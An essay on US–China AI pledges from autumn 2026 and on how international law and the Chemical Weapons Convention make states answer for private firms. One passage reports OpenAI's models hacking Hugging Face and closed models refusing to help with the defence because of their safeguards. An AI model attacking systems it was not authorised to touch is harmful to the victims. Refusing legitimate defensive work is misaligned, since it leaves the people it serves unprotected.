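# State control over domestic AI firms and the credibility of national compliance pledges

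## What a state promises when private firms build the AI

International agreements bind states, but advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes mostly from companies. In both the United States and China, firms train the models, run the data centres and design the chips. A pledge about AI is a state's commitment to other states, legally binding or not, about AI activity under its jurisdiction. A government that makes one is largely promising how others will behave. Its rivals have to judge both whether it means what it promises and whether it could make its companies comply. Lawyers and political scientists studied this problem in chemicals, machine tools and trade long before AI. It became a practical problem for AI in the autumn of 2026, when Washington and Beijing began to make each other promises.

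### The understandings of September to November 2026

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on chips out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

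Within a week, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not a future system.) The Chinese State Council's text is nearly identical but has "AI" wherever the White House wrote "SI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) printed the two side by side. The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

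Before President Donald Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

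The Chinese account is less detailed. Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI's security risks, and for AI to always remain under human control, in the readout from the state news agency Xinhua, carried by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Neither guardrails nor military decisions appear in it. The omission doesn't prove that Beijing disagrees, since governments choose what to put in a readout, but it leaves American officials as the main source on what China has promised. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

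Other governments want more. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

### What the companies would have to do

Through the incident channel, a government can pass on only what it knows, and it may know very little. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that closed American models refused to help with the defence because of their safeguards, so the company used an open model from China. Both the developer of the attacking models and the victim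 were private companies. For Beijing to learn of such an event through an official channel, someone at one of those companies has to notice it, recognise that it should be reported, and tell Washington quickly. Beijing depends on Chinese labs in the same way. Companies have reasons to delay, including embarrassment, lawsuits and the risk that a foreign government will learn about their weak spots.

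Some firms would cooperate anyway. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the Security Council for shared incident reporting, although Roytburg found American technology companies divided over their proposals. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the plan before the September talks was to ask laboratories on both sides to share threat information, which is weaker than requiring them to.

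The dialogue on testing similarly depends on the companies that build advanced models, because they hold much of the knowledge of how to test them. Two treasuries will have few "best practices" to exchange unless the companies let their own government see their methods and accept that a competitor's government will see them too.

Nobody has defined the guardrails, so it is impossible to say what they would require of anyone. If they came to mean tests before release, each government would have to make its developers submit models and wait for the results. A limit on the size of training runs would extend beyond developers, because the companies that own the data centres would have to measure and disclose what their customers do. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends turning a governance goal into a concrete, checkable claim before choosing a method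 of verification, which nobody has yet done for "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The military understanding depends least on companies, because armed forces take orders from the state. Contractors would have to build systems in which a person approves an attack, and keep that step when they update the software, but the government is the customer and can write this into the contract. Doubts about this promise mostly concern the governments themselves and the meaning of "major".

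### Who could break an agreement

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. They have the most direct opportunities to break a state's pledge, because they can train a model beyond an agreed limit, skip a safety test, report test results selectively, or keep quiet about an incident.

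Labs need compute, meaning time on the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Many rent it from cloud providers, which own the data centres. A cloud provider can undermine an agreement without training anything, by renting to a customer whose identity or purpose it has not checked. That customer may be in another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where, according to AsiaOne, Chinese entities can rent computing power.

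Chipmakers such as Nvidia are one step further up the supply chain. A chipmaker can ship to a front company or not look closely at an order that makes little sense for the firm placing it. The buyer may be a cloud provider, lab, trading company or university, and it can resell the chips, move them abroad or lie about what they are for.

Independent developers are individuals or small teams outside the large companies. They can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. They can remove the model's safeguards without buying many chips or signing a contract with a lab.

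Several of these acts may be legal where they happen. For example, a cloud provider with no duty to ask who its customers are commits no offence by not asking. The pledge still fails, and the foreign government that received it will not care much that nobody broke a domestic law.

### Will, power, knowledge and reach

A state can guarantee that its companies comply only if it has the will to comply, legal power over the firms, knowledge of what they do, and the physical or technical means to stop them. For each of these four conditions, there is a historical case, or something close to one, in which a state lacked only that condition.

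The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian pharmaceutical front. The Soviet government controlled Biopreparat's staff, budget and buildings and knew what went on there, but it did not intend to comply.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the president lacked the legal power to enforce an international commitment. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush accepted the ruling and directed state courts to carry it out. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum was binding on Texas, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. The national government had wanted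 to comply, knew the facts, and had the prisoner on its own soil, but it could not make Texas review the conviction. Texas is not a company, but a government can face the same difficulty with a private firm.

The example for knowledge involves private firms directly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, China had agreed to end production of the gas CFC-11 by 2010, and it had banned the gas at home. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions were rising again, and a second group later used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the rise to eastern China. Makers of insulating foam had been using the gas illegally. Emissions fell after the authorities cracked down. The example is imperfect because local officials may have known more than Beijing did, but the central government had the law and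 the means to enforce it, and outsiders with air samplers seem to have raised the alarm.

An order to a company has no effect on copies the company has already given away. In 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group, put plans for a 3D-printed pistol online. The US State Department invoked its export rules and ordered the group to take the files down, and the group complied within days. By then people had downloaded the plans about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites outside the department's control.

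### Cheating and being unable to deliver

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of governments in this position in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with their foreign counterparts. At the second, each bargains at home with those whose consent the deal needs, such as legislators, ministries and interest groups. Putnam calls this second stage ratification, by which he means any domestic process, formal or informal, needed to approve or carry out a deal. A country's win-set is all the deals that would be ratified. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

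Under this broad definition, AI companies count as ratifiers even though they cast no vote. Suppose a government is considering pledges to report incidents, to test models before release, and to cap the size of training runs. Its AI companies would tolerate the first two and defy the third. If the government can compel them, all three pledges may lie in its win-set. If it cannot, the cap lies outside the win-set and will fail at home even if a negotiator signs it.

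Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a state breaks an agreement because it cannot deliver at home, and voluntary defection when it cheats despite being able to deliver. The two need different remedies. Threats and penalties can deter cheating. They do much less about inability, since a government threatened with sanctions still cannot enforce an order that its courts will not uphold, or stop a training run that it does not know about. New laws, inspectors and reporting duties would help with inability, as would a more modest pledge.

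A rival that detects a forbidden training run in a private data centre may be unable to tell whether the government ordered the run, tolerated it or knew nothing about it, because the buildings and power consumption look the same in each case. Governments also have reasons to keep this unclear. They gain in negotiations by understating the win-set ("my companies would never accept that"), a bargaining tactic Putnam discusses, and they can use the same claim as an excuse after a breach.

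The two labels don't fit well when a government declines to acquire the means of keeping its word. If Washington signs a pledge on guardrails and then refuses to pass any regulation, its later inability to control a lab is real but also chosen. The same is true of Beijing if it never asks its labs for the information that an incident channel would need. Such inability is closer to cheating than to bad luck, at least where the government had the time and the votes, or the authority, to act.

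### Guarantees and best efforts

How serious a failure is depends on what the state promised. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, a duty to bring about an outcome, from an obligation of conduct, a duty to make proper efforts towards it. If a state promises that no company on its territory will train a model above a certain size, a secret run breaks the promise, however hard the state tried to prevent it. If the state promises to license and inspect large data centres, a secret run does not break the promise as long as the state did the licensing and inspecting properly.

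A promise about results is worth more to a rival than a promise about conduct, but it is harder to believe. A state that lacks power, knowledge or reach can honestly promise only conduct. The autumn's statements mix the two. Bessent's sentence about military operations describes a result, while an exchange of testing methods is conduct. Xi's call in Shenzhen was for communication and coordination, which two governments can certainly carry out, and also for AI that always remains under human control, which neither can guarantee.

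A few more terms belong to the subject.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Discounting | Lowering one's estimate that a state will keep a pledge, because the state may be unwilling, unable or unaware |
| Attribution | The legal step by which conduct counts as the state's own act |
| Due diligence | A state's duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm or violations by private actors it can influence |
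| Implementing legislation | National law that makes a treaty's rules binding on people and companies |
| National authority | The office a state designates to collect declarations, host inspectors and deal with the treaty body |
| Delegated enforcer | A private company that the state requires to check, report or refuse its own customers |
| Know-your-customer duty | A legal duty to establish who a customer is and what the purchase is for |
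| Audience cost | The political price a leader pays at home for breaking a public commitment |

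## When a state is legally responsible for what its firms do

If a lab breaks a limit that its government has agreed with a rival, the government is not automatically responsible, because the conduct of private people and companies is generally not an act of the state. The International Law Commission, a group of jurists who codify law for the United Nations, set out the rules in *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is "attributable to the State" and breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

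A state is not legally responsible for everything its citizens and companies do, though in theory the law could make it so. The International Law Commission gives two reasons in its commentary: states should answer only for what they do as organisations, and people acting on their own account are not agents of the government.

State responsibility also requires the breach of a legal obligation. Governments can bind themselves through informal documents if they mean to, but there is little sign that the United States and China meant their promises of autumn 2026 to be binding. If either government breaks such a promise, the other can complain or retaliate politically, but it probably has no legal claim unless the two have turned the pledge into a binding agreement. How far each government answered for its companies under such an agreement would depend mostly on the wording.

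### When a company's act counts as the state's

The simplest case is an organ of the state, such as a ministry, an army unit, a court or a provincial government, whose conduct Article 4 attributes to the state. If a military laboratory trains a forbidden model, the state is responsible, and under Article 7 this holds even if the laboratory disobeyed orders. A national government's limited constitutional power over a province is no defence either. Texas, which counts as an organ of the United States, executed Medellín in defiance of Washington. In January 2009 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the execution had put the United States in breach of an order of the court. Lack of control therefore does not excuse a government from responsibility for a province's conduct, though it may for a company's.

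Article 5 deals with bodies outside the state to which national law gives governmental authority. One example in the commentary is a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. If a government empowered an AI company to license other companies' training runs, Article 5 might cover that licensing, but it would not cover training a model for sale, which is ordinary business. A duty to check its own customers would probably not bring the company under Article 5, because the International Law Commission regards the bodies covered as "a narrow category" and requires a specific grant of public authority.

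Article 8 applies when a private party acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the rule. A forbidden training run is the state's act if a ministry told the lab to carry it out, but not if the ministry is only the lab's biggest customer.

Owning shares in a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. A company is legally separate from its owners, including a government, unless it is a mere device for fraud or evasion. The commentary draws on decisions of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which heard disputes arising from the 1979 revolution. In one case, the tribunal did not hold Iran responsible for property seized by its national oil company, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. It held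 Iran responsible in cases where the evidence showed that the government had used its ownership or control to obtain a particular result.

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for a private act if it later acknowledges and adopts the act as its own. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ held in 1980 that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became one when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and Iranian authorities decided to prolong it. Verbal approval alone is usually not enough. A government that discovered a forbidden AI model and gave it to its armed forces would go beyond approval, and a rival could argue that it had adopted the training run.

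### How much control is enough

The leading cases on Article 8 concern armed groups. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua tried to hold the United States responsible for everything done by the contras, rebels it financed and equipped. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general. Nicaragua needed to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and the contras' dependence on American money was not enough to prove this.

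In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this test as too demanding. It required only "overall control", meaning that the state must help plan and supervise a force's military operations as well as finance and equip it, but need not direct each operation. The International Law Commission played down the conflict between the two tests because the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, not whether a state was responsible.

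The ICJ returned to effective control in the *Bosnia Genocide* case (2007). Serbia had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army that carried out the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995. The court held that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed or effectively controlled the killings. It also found overall control unsuitable for deciding state responsibility, because that test would make states responsible for the acts of people too loosely connected to them. Most claimants will therefore probably face the stricter effective control test.

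Suppose a government funds a lab, finds chips for it and helps plan its research, and the lab then carries out a forbidden run on its own initiative. The state might be responsible under the overall control test, although it is unclear whether a test that judges devised for armed groups would apply to companies. Under the effective control test, a rival state would have to prove that the government directed that particular run. Foreign governments rarely have such evidence unless their intelligence is very good.

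### Responsibility for failing to prevent harm

The ICJ did not treat the Srebrenica massacre as Serbia's act, but it held that Serbia had broken its own duty to try to prevent genocide, given its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. Due diligence is thus a separate basis for responsibility, in which the claimant accepts that someone else did the harm but argues that the state neglected its own duty.

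The ICJ used similar reasoning in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court said a state may not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

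The standard in *Corfu Channel* depends on what the government knew, which is hard for outsiders to prove. The court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew of everything that happened there. But because that control keeps the victim from collecting evidence, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A government with only satellite images and electricity data on a rival's data centres would have to argue from inference.

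In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river between the two countries. The ICJ held that due diligence requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including monitoring private operators. Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had been careless about pollution. It did prove that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising the mills without first informing the two countries' river commission. Missed notifications are easier to prove than poor supervision, which is a reason to include notification deadlines in an AI agreement.

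#### The 2011 opinion on seabed mining

The closest parallel to a government and its AI companies is a state that sponsors deep-sea mining beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about ten thousand people, wanted to sponsor a company but worried that it could not pay for any damage. After Nauru raised this concern, the International Seabed Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for advice. The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

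The convention gives sponsoring states a responsibility "to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules. The Chamber held that this is an obligation of conduct, a duty "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", rather than a guarantee that contractors will comply. A sponsor must pass laws and regulations and back them with administrative measures. Riskier activities require more care, and measures that are adequate today may become inadequate as knowledge improves. The general standard is the same for rich and poor states, because otherwise companies could look for lenient "sponsors of convenience".

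ITLOS also held that a contract between the sponsoring state and the company is no substitute for legislation. Other states may be unable to see the contract, and they cannot invoke it against the sponsoring state. Voluntary safety commitments that labs make to their own government have much the same weakness. If a state had promised to "ensure" its labs' compliance and could point only to such commitments, it would struggle to show that it had kept its promise.

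The opinion can leave victims without compensation. A sponsor that does everything required of it owes nothing, even if its contractor ruins a stretch of seabed, goes bankrupt and cannot pay the full cost it owes. Some states had argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder, but the ITLOS Chamber found no basis for this in the convention or in customary law. The sponsor also owes nothing if it was careless but nobody can show that its carelessness caused the damage, because the Chamber refused to presume a causal link. The Chamber suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund to cover such losses.

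Bosnia had met the same obstacle in 2007, when the ICJ awarded it no compensation for Serbia's failure to act because Bosnia could not show that Serbian efforts would have stopped the massacre. For AI, the gap in compensation could be large, since a dangerous model might do far more damage than its developer could pay for. A trust fund also would not resolve a rival's complaint that a forbidden model exists, because paying compensation would not remove the model.

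#### The 2025 opinion on climate change

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the due diligence standard to greenhouse gas emissions, most of which come from private activity. The court said that states have a duty to regulate private actors and are responsible if they fail to do so. It therefore considered irrelevant some governments' objection that they could not be responsible for what private actors emit.

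The court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent". A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and working enforcement. It must seek scientific information, assess risks, and in some cases notify and consult other states. It must not ignore a plausible risk because the science is uncertain. More capable states have to do more, so if courts applied similar reasoning to AI, the United States and China could hardly argue that they lack the means.

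An obligation of result may require a state only to adopt a policy, as some climate obligations do. The International Court of Justice held that a policy adopted as a formality does not meet such an obligation, because the policy must be able to achieve its goal. It also confirmed that a state can be responsible before any damage occurs. Claimants have to prove damage and its cause only when they seek reparation. If an AI treaty required each party to enact a licensing law, a party whose law provided for no inspectors would probably be in breach, even if no lab had yet misbehaved.

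### Does due diligence already cover AI?

Judges developed these duties in cases about mines, rivers, the seabed and the climate. Legal scholars disagree about how far they extend to digital technology when no treaty says so. *"Cyber Due Diligence"* (Coco and Dias, 2021) argues that a patchwork of existing protective duties already applies to harmful cyber operations. In a submission to UN experts that year, the US government said it had not found enough state practice to show that due diligence was a general obligation.

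Most legal writing on state responsibility for AI focuses on weapons. Boutin (2023), in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a state can be responsible even before it deploys a system, if it fails to ensure during development or purchase that the system complies with international law. The state's duties would then cover its contractors' work, but the argument concerns technology that the state itself intends to use, so it applies less directly to a lab training a commercial model.

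The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), which the United States has signed, has a weaker rule for companies than for governments. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, parties must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, but they may choose how.

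The climate opinion would not transfer easily to AI. The court relied on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which established both the danger and its cause. Experts on AI disagree much more about how likely the worst outcomes are. Precaution would help a claimant, but probably not enough to justify an equally stringent standard. The customary duty also concerns significant harm or the risk of it, and passing a limit that two governments agreed on does not by itself make a training run harmful. Without a treaty, the rival would have to show that the run endangered other states, whereas under a treaty it would have to show only that the run passed the limit and that the state was responsible for it.

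### The rule for outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains the best-known exception to the default rule. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised by allowing companies and making states responsible for them. Under Article VI, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including the activities of non-governmental entities, which require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (reprinted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*).

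In *Responsibility in Space Law*, the International Institute of Space Law distinguishes a state's duties to bear responsibility for national activities, ensure they conform to the treaty, and authorise and supervise private ones. It describes the "assimilation of actions by private persons to the State" as unusual in international law. On this reading, a government cannot defend itself by showing that it supervised the company well. Some lawyers read the article more narrowly, as a strong duty of supervision.

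The treaty does not define "national activities". The phrase appears only in the first sentence of Article VI, as Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* points out. If an American lab trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the training could count as a national activity of the United States, the host country, or both. Anyone who copied Article VI into an AI treaty would first have to settle whose activity this is.

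In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission for fear that they would be too small to track. Swarm later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. The broad reading of Article VI makes the United States internationally responsible for the satellites, even though it had forbidden their launch. No claim for damage arose because the satellites hit nothing.

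### A secret training run under four treaty wordings

Suppose two states agree that no model may be trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. A private lab in one of them trains a model with three times as many, splitting the work between several data centres and reporting each part as ordinary commercial computing. The government neither orders the run nor knows of it, and the rival state finds out eight months later.

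If the treaty forbids "the Parties" to exceed the limit and does not mention companies, the state has probably not broken it. The rival could argue that banning only government training makes no sense in an industry made up of companies, so the parties must have meant to include them. Treaties must be interpreted in good faith and in light of their purpose, so this argument has some chance, but it runs against the default rule. The rival might also invoke the general duty to prevent harm, but that claim faces the difficulties already described.

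If each party promises its best efforts to prevent such runs, a breach depends on how the government behaved. A run alone does not break the promise, but a state that had rules and never enforced them has broken it.

A promise to "ensure" that companies respect the limit leads to almost the same answer, if judges follow the 2011 opinion. The difference is that the state must now, at a minimum, have legislation, administrative measures and real supervision. Another tribunal might read "ensure" as a guarantee. The seabed convention expressly exempts diligent sponsors from liability for damage their contractors cause, and an AI treaty might have no such exemption. ITLOS also compared the French, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Russian texts with the English one to reach its interpretation, and Washington and Beijing would need to check that their two versions mean the same thing.

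If a clause modelled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is read broadly, the state is responsible for a company's training run that exceeds the limit, however careful the state was. A flat promise that no company will exceed the limit has the same effect. The International Law Commission allows for this, since a "specific undertaking or guarantee" displaces the default rule.

If the state owns 40 percent of the lab and appoints a director, this changes nothing under a treaty that does not mention companies, unless the government used its shares or its director to bring about the run. Under the Article VI wording, the stake makes no difference because the state was already responsible. The stake matters most where the state has promised efforts, because due diligence depends on the means a state has. A large shareholder with a seat on the board can ask questions, see accounts and perhaps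 block a project, so a tribunal could reasonably expect more of it than of a government with no stake. State ownership may therefore be stronger evidence that a government was careless than that the company acted on its behalf.

| Treaty wording | Careful government | Careless government | Effect of the state's 40 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent about companies | Not responsible | Probably not responsible, unless it failed in a general duty to prevent harm | None, unless the state used it to direct the run |
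| Best efforts | Not responsible | Responsible for its own neglect | Raises the effort expected |
| Duty to ensure | Not responsible, if it had adequate laws and enforced them | Responsible for its own neglect | Raises the effort expected |
| Article VI responsibility | Responsible | Responsible, and also in breach of its duty to supervise | None |

The wording also determines what the rival has to find out. If the treaty does not address responsibility for firms, the rival must prove that the government was behind the run, which it usually cannot see. If states promise only to make efforts, the rival has to know how well the other country's regulators do their work. Under the Article VI wording, it needs to prove only that the run took place and that the lab was the other state's responsibility. For governments that distrust each other, this is the main attraction of the strict wording.

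### Countermeasures

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it and make reparation. Courts would rarely enforce these duties between the United States and China, because neither accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In practice, the injured state would have to act for itself.

Countermeasures are steps that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but are lawful in response to another state's wrongful act. Articles 49 to 53 limit them. The injured state must aim to bring the other back into compliance, not to punish it. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must be reversible as far as possible. Before acting, it must call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, except when taking urgent steps to protect its rights.

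Because of these limits, the wording of a pledge affects how a rival may respond. If a government has kept a promise of best efforts, it has committed no wrongful act, and its rival may not take countermeasures or suspend the treaty for breach. Unless the treaty had an exit clause, the rival would have to observe the treaty's limit while a lab on the other side kept a model three times over it. The rival could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing to sell chips that no treaty obliges it to sell. Even when countermeasures are lawful, a matching training run would be an awkward one because nobody can untrain a model, although its owner can delete it.

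In a wider agreement, states that suffered no particular injury might also want to respond to a breach. The jurists who drafted the Articles could not agree on whether to allow this. According to the debates recorded in *State responsibility* (2001), supporters thought that states would otherwise be powerless against serious breaches, while opponents feared "bullying small States" and a "do-it-yourself" system of sanctions. The jurists deleted the draft article and left the question open.

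### Would strict responsibility keep states out?

A government that accepts the Article VI wording takes on responsibility for acts it may be unable to foresee or prevent, so it might refuse to sign, or insist on a limit so high that no lab would reach it. Nauru's history gives this worry some support. Nauru feared the cost of sponsorship. The Chamber ruled out strict liability in February 2011, and that July the Seabed Authority approved applications from companies that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The sponsorships might have gone ahead anyway, but the ruling must have made them easier. Robison, in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment*, questions whether the strict rule still fits even the space industry, which increasingly operates without governments.

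Strict responsibility may also make governments less honest, because a state that discovered a secret run would prove its own breach by reporting it. If the state had promised only its best efforts, prompt reporting would be evidence of diligence. The disincentive to report is a serious drawback for a channel that depends on governments volunteering bad news.

Supporters of strict responsibility can cite the Outer Space Treaty, which more than a hundred states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Private companies did very little in space in 1967, when the treaty was signed, so states gave up little by accepting responsibility for them. A rocket launch is also much harder to hide than a training run.

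Negotiators can make responsibility strict and still limit the consequences for the state. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea notes that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with limits on the amount. The United States requires the companies it licenses to launch rockets to carry insurance, which passes part of its own risk to them. In an AI treaty, a state could be responsible for every training run above the limit but owe nothing further, and face no countermeasures, if it reported the run within a fixed time, stopped it and had the model deleted or secured. This would give the state a reason to look for violations and admit them. The arrangement would fail if the lab had already released the model.

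That reply seems good enough for a narrow agreement between the United States and China on the very largest training runs, because such runs involve few companies and sites, and both governments have the resources to watch them. If an agreement also covered small developers, or many poorer countries, holding states strictly responsible would probably leave it with fewer members and make those members less candid. A duty to ensure, with a fund for damage that nobody else pays for, seems better for that kind of agreement.

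## How the Chemical Weapons Convention binds private firms

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a duty to ensure that a whole industry complies. It came into force on April 29, 1997, and bans chemical weapons completely. Many of the chemicals used to make them are also used in ink, pesticides and medicines, so the treaty had to cover civilian plants. Bowman (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, called its system of checks the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty. The treaty gives designers of an AI agreement a tested way to turn a promise between governments into a duty on a company. It also shows how a willing government can fall almost three years behind on such a promise.

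### From the treaty to the factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only states, so Article VII requires each member to designate a national authority and pass its own laws. A member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to states, and must make violations a crime. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. An engineer who helped to build a foreign poison gas plant, as West Germans did at Rabta in Libya in the 1980s, would now be committing a crime under their own country's law. But this extension covers only "natural persons", so a member need not punish companies for what they do abroad. An AI treaty would have to cover companies' actions abroad as well, because a lab can easily train a model overseas.

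Article VI covers legitimate chemistry. It requires members to "adopt the necessary measures to ensure" that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes, and to open certain plants to inspection, depending on what the plants make and how much. The treaty sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them. A fourth category covers most other large organic chemical plants.

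| Category | Examples | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Almost any production | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating drug), amiton, thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg and 1 tonne respectively | Ten times as much |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Most carbon compounds outside the schedules | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

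The Convention comes close to banning Schedule 1 chemicals. Members may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and Britain, for example, requires a licence even to possess them, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*.

The convention's Schedule 2 rules affect ordinary businesses. Suppose an ink maker uses 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent one chemical step from mustard gas. Under the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the company's government must declare the plant's address and owner, the quantities, and the chemical's purpose. The government reports past use within 90 days of the end of each year and planned use 60 days before the next year starts. If the company adds to its plans later, the government must report the change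 at least five days before the work begins.

Because 12 tonnes is above the inspection threshold of 10, the OPCW will also send inspectors. On the first visit, they assess how risky the plant is and draft a facility agreement, which sets out how later visits will work. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice, and a visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors compare the company's records with the declaration and take samples to check that the plant is not making undeclared chemicals.

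The OPCW inspects plants in the fourth category much less often. It picks them at random, and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* caps the number of visits. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 plants and other organic plants together may receive at most 20 inspections, or three plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites if that is lower. In 2000 the United States expected to declare about 475 of the less sensitive sites. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would visit each one about once every 24 years.

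Article IX provides for challenge inspections when routine visits cannot settle a suspicion. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected member can shield sensitive equipment but cannot refuse the visit. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have been afraid of finding nothing, or of provoking a challenge in return.

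### Three years late

The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, and the United States ratified it the next day. The first industry declarations were due 30 days after the treaty came into force, but the government still needed a statute requiring private companies to file declarations and admit inspectors.

The Senate passed such a bill unanimously that May. The House then attached the text to a bill imposing sanctions over Iran's missile programme. Bowman recounts that President Bill Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998 because of the sanctions and did not object to the chemical provisions. Congress then put the same text into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed in October 1998.

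The Commerce Department issued rules for industry another 14 months later, on December 30, 1999. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* blames the delay on bureaucratic wrangling as well as the late statute, and describes the whole period as "technical U.S. non-compliance". The United States submitted its first industry declarations in March 2000 and completed its first domestic industry inspection that May, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2006).

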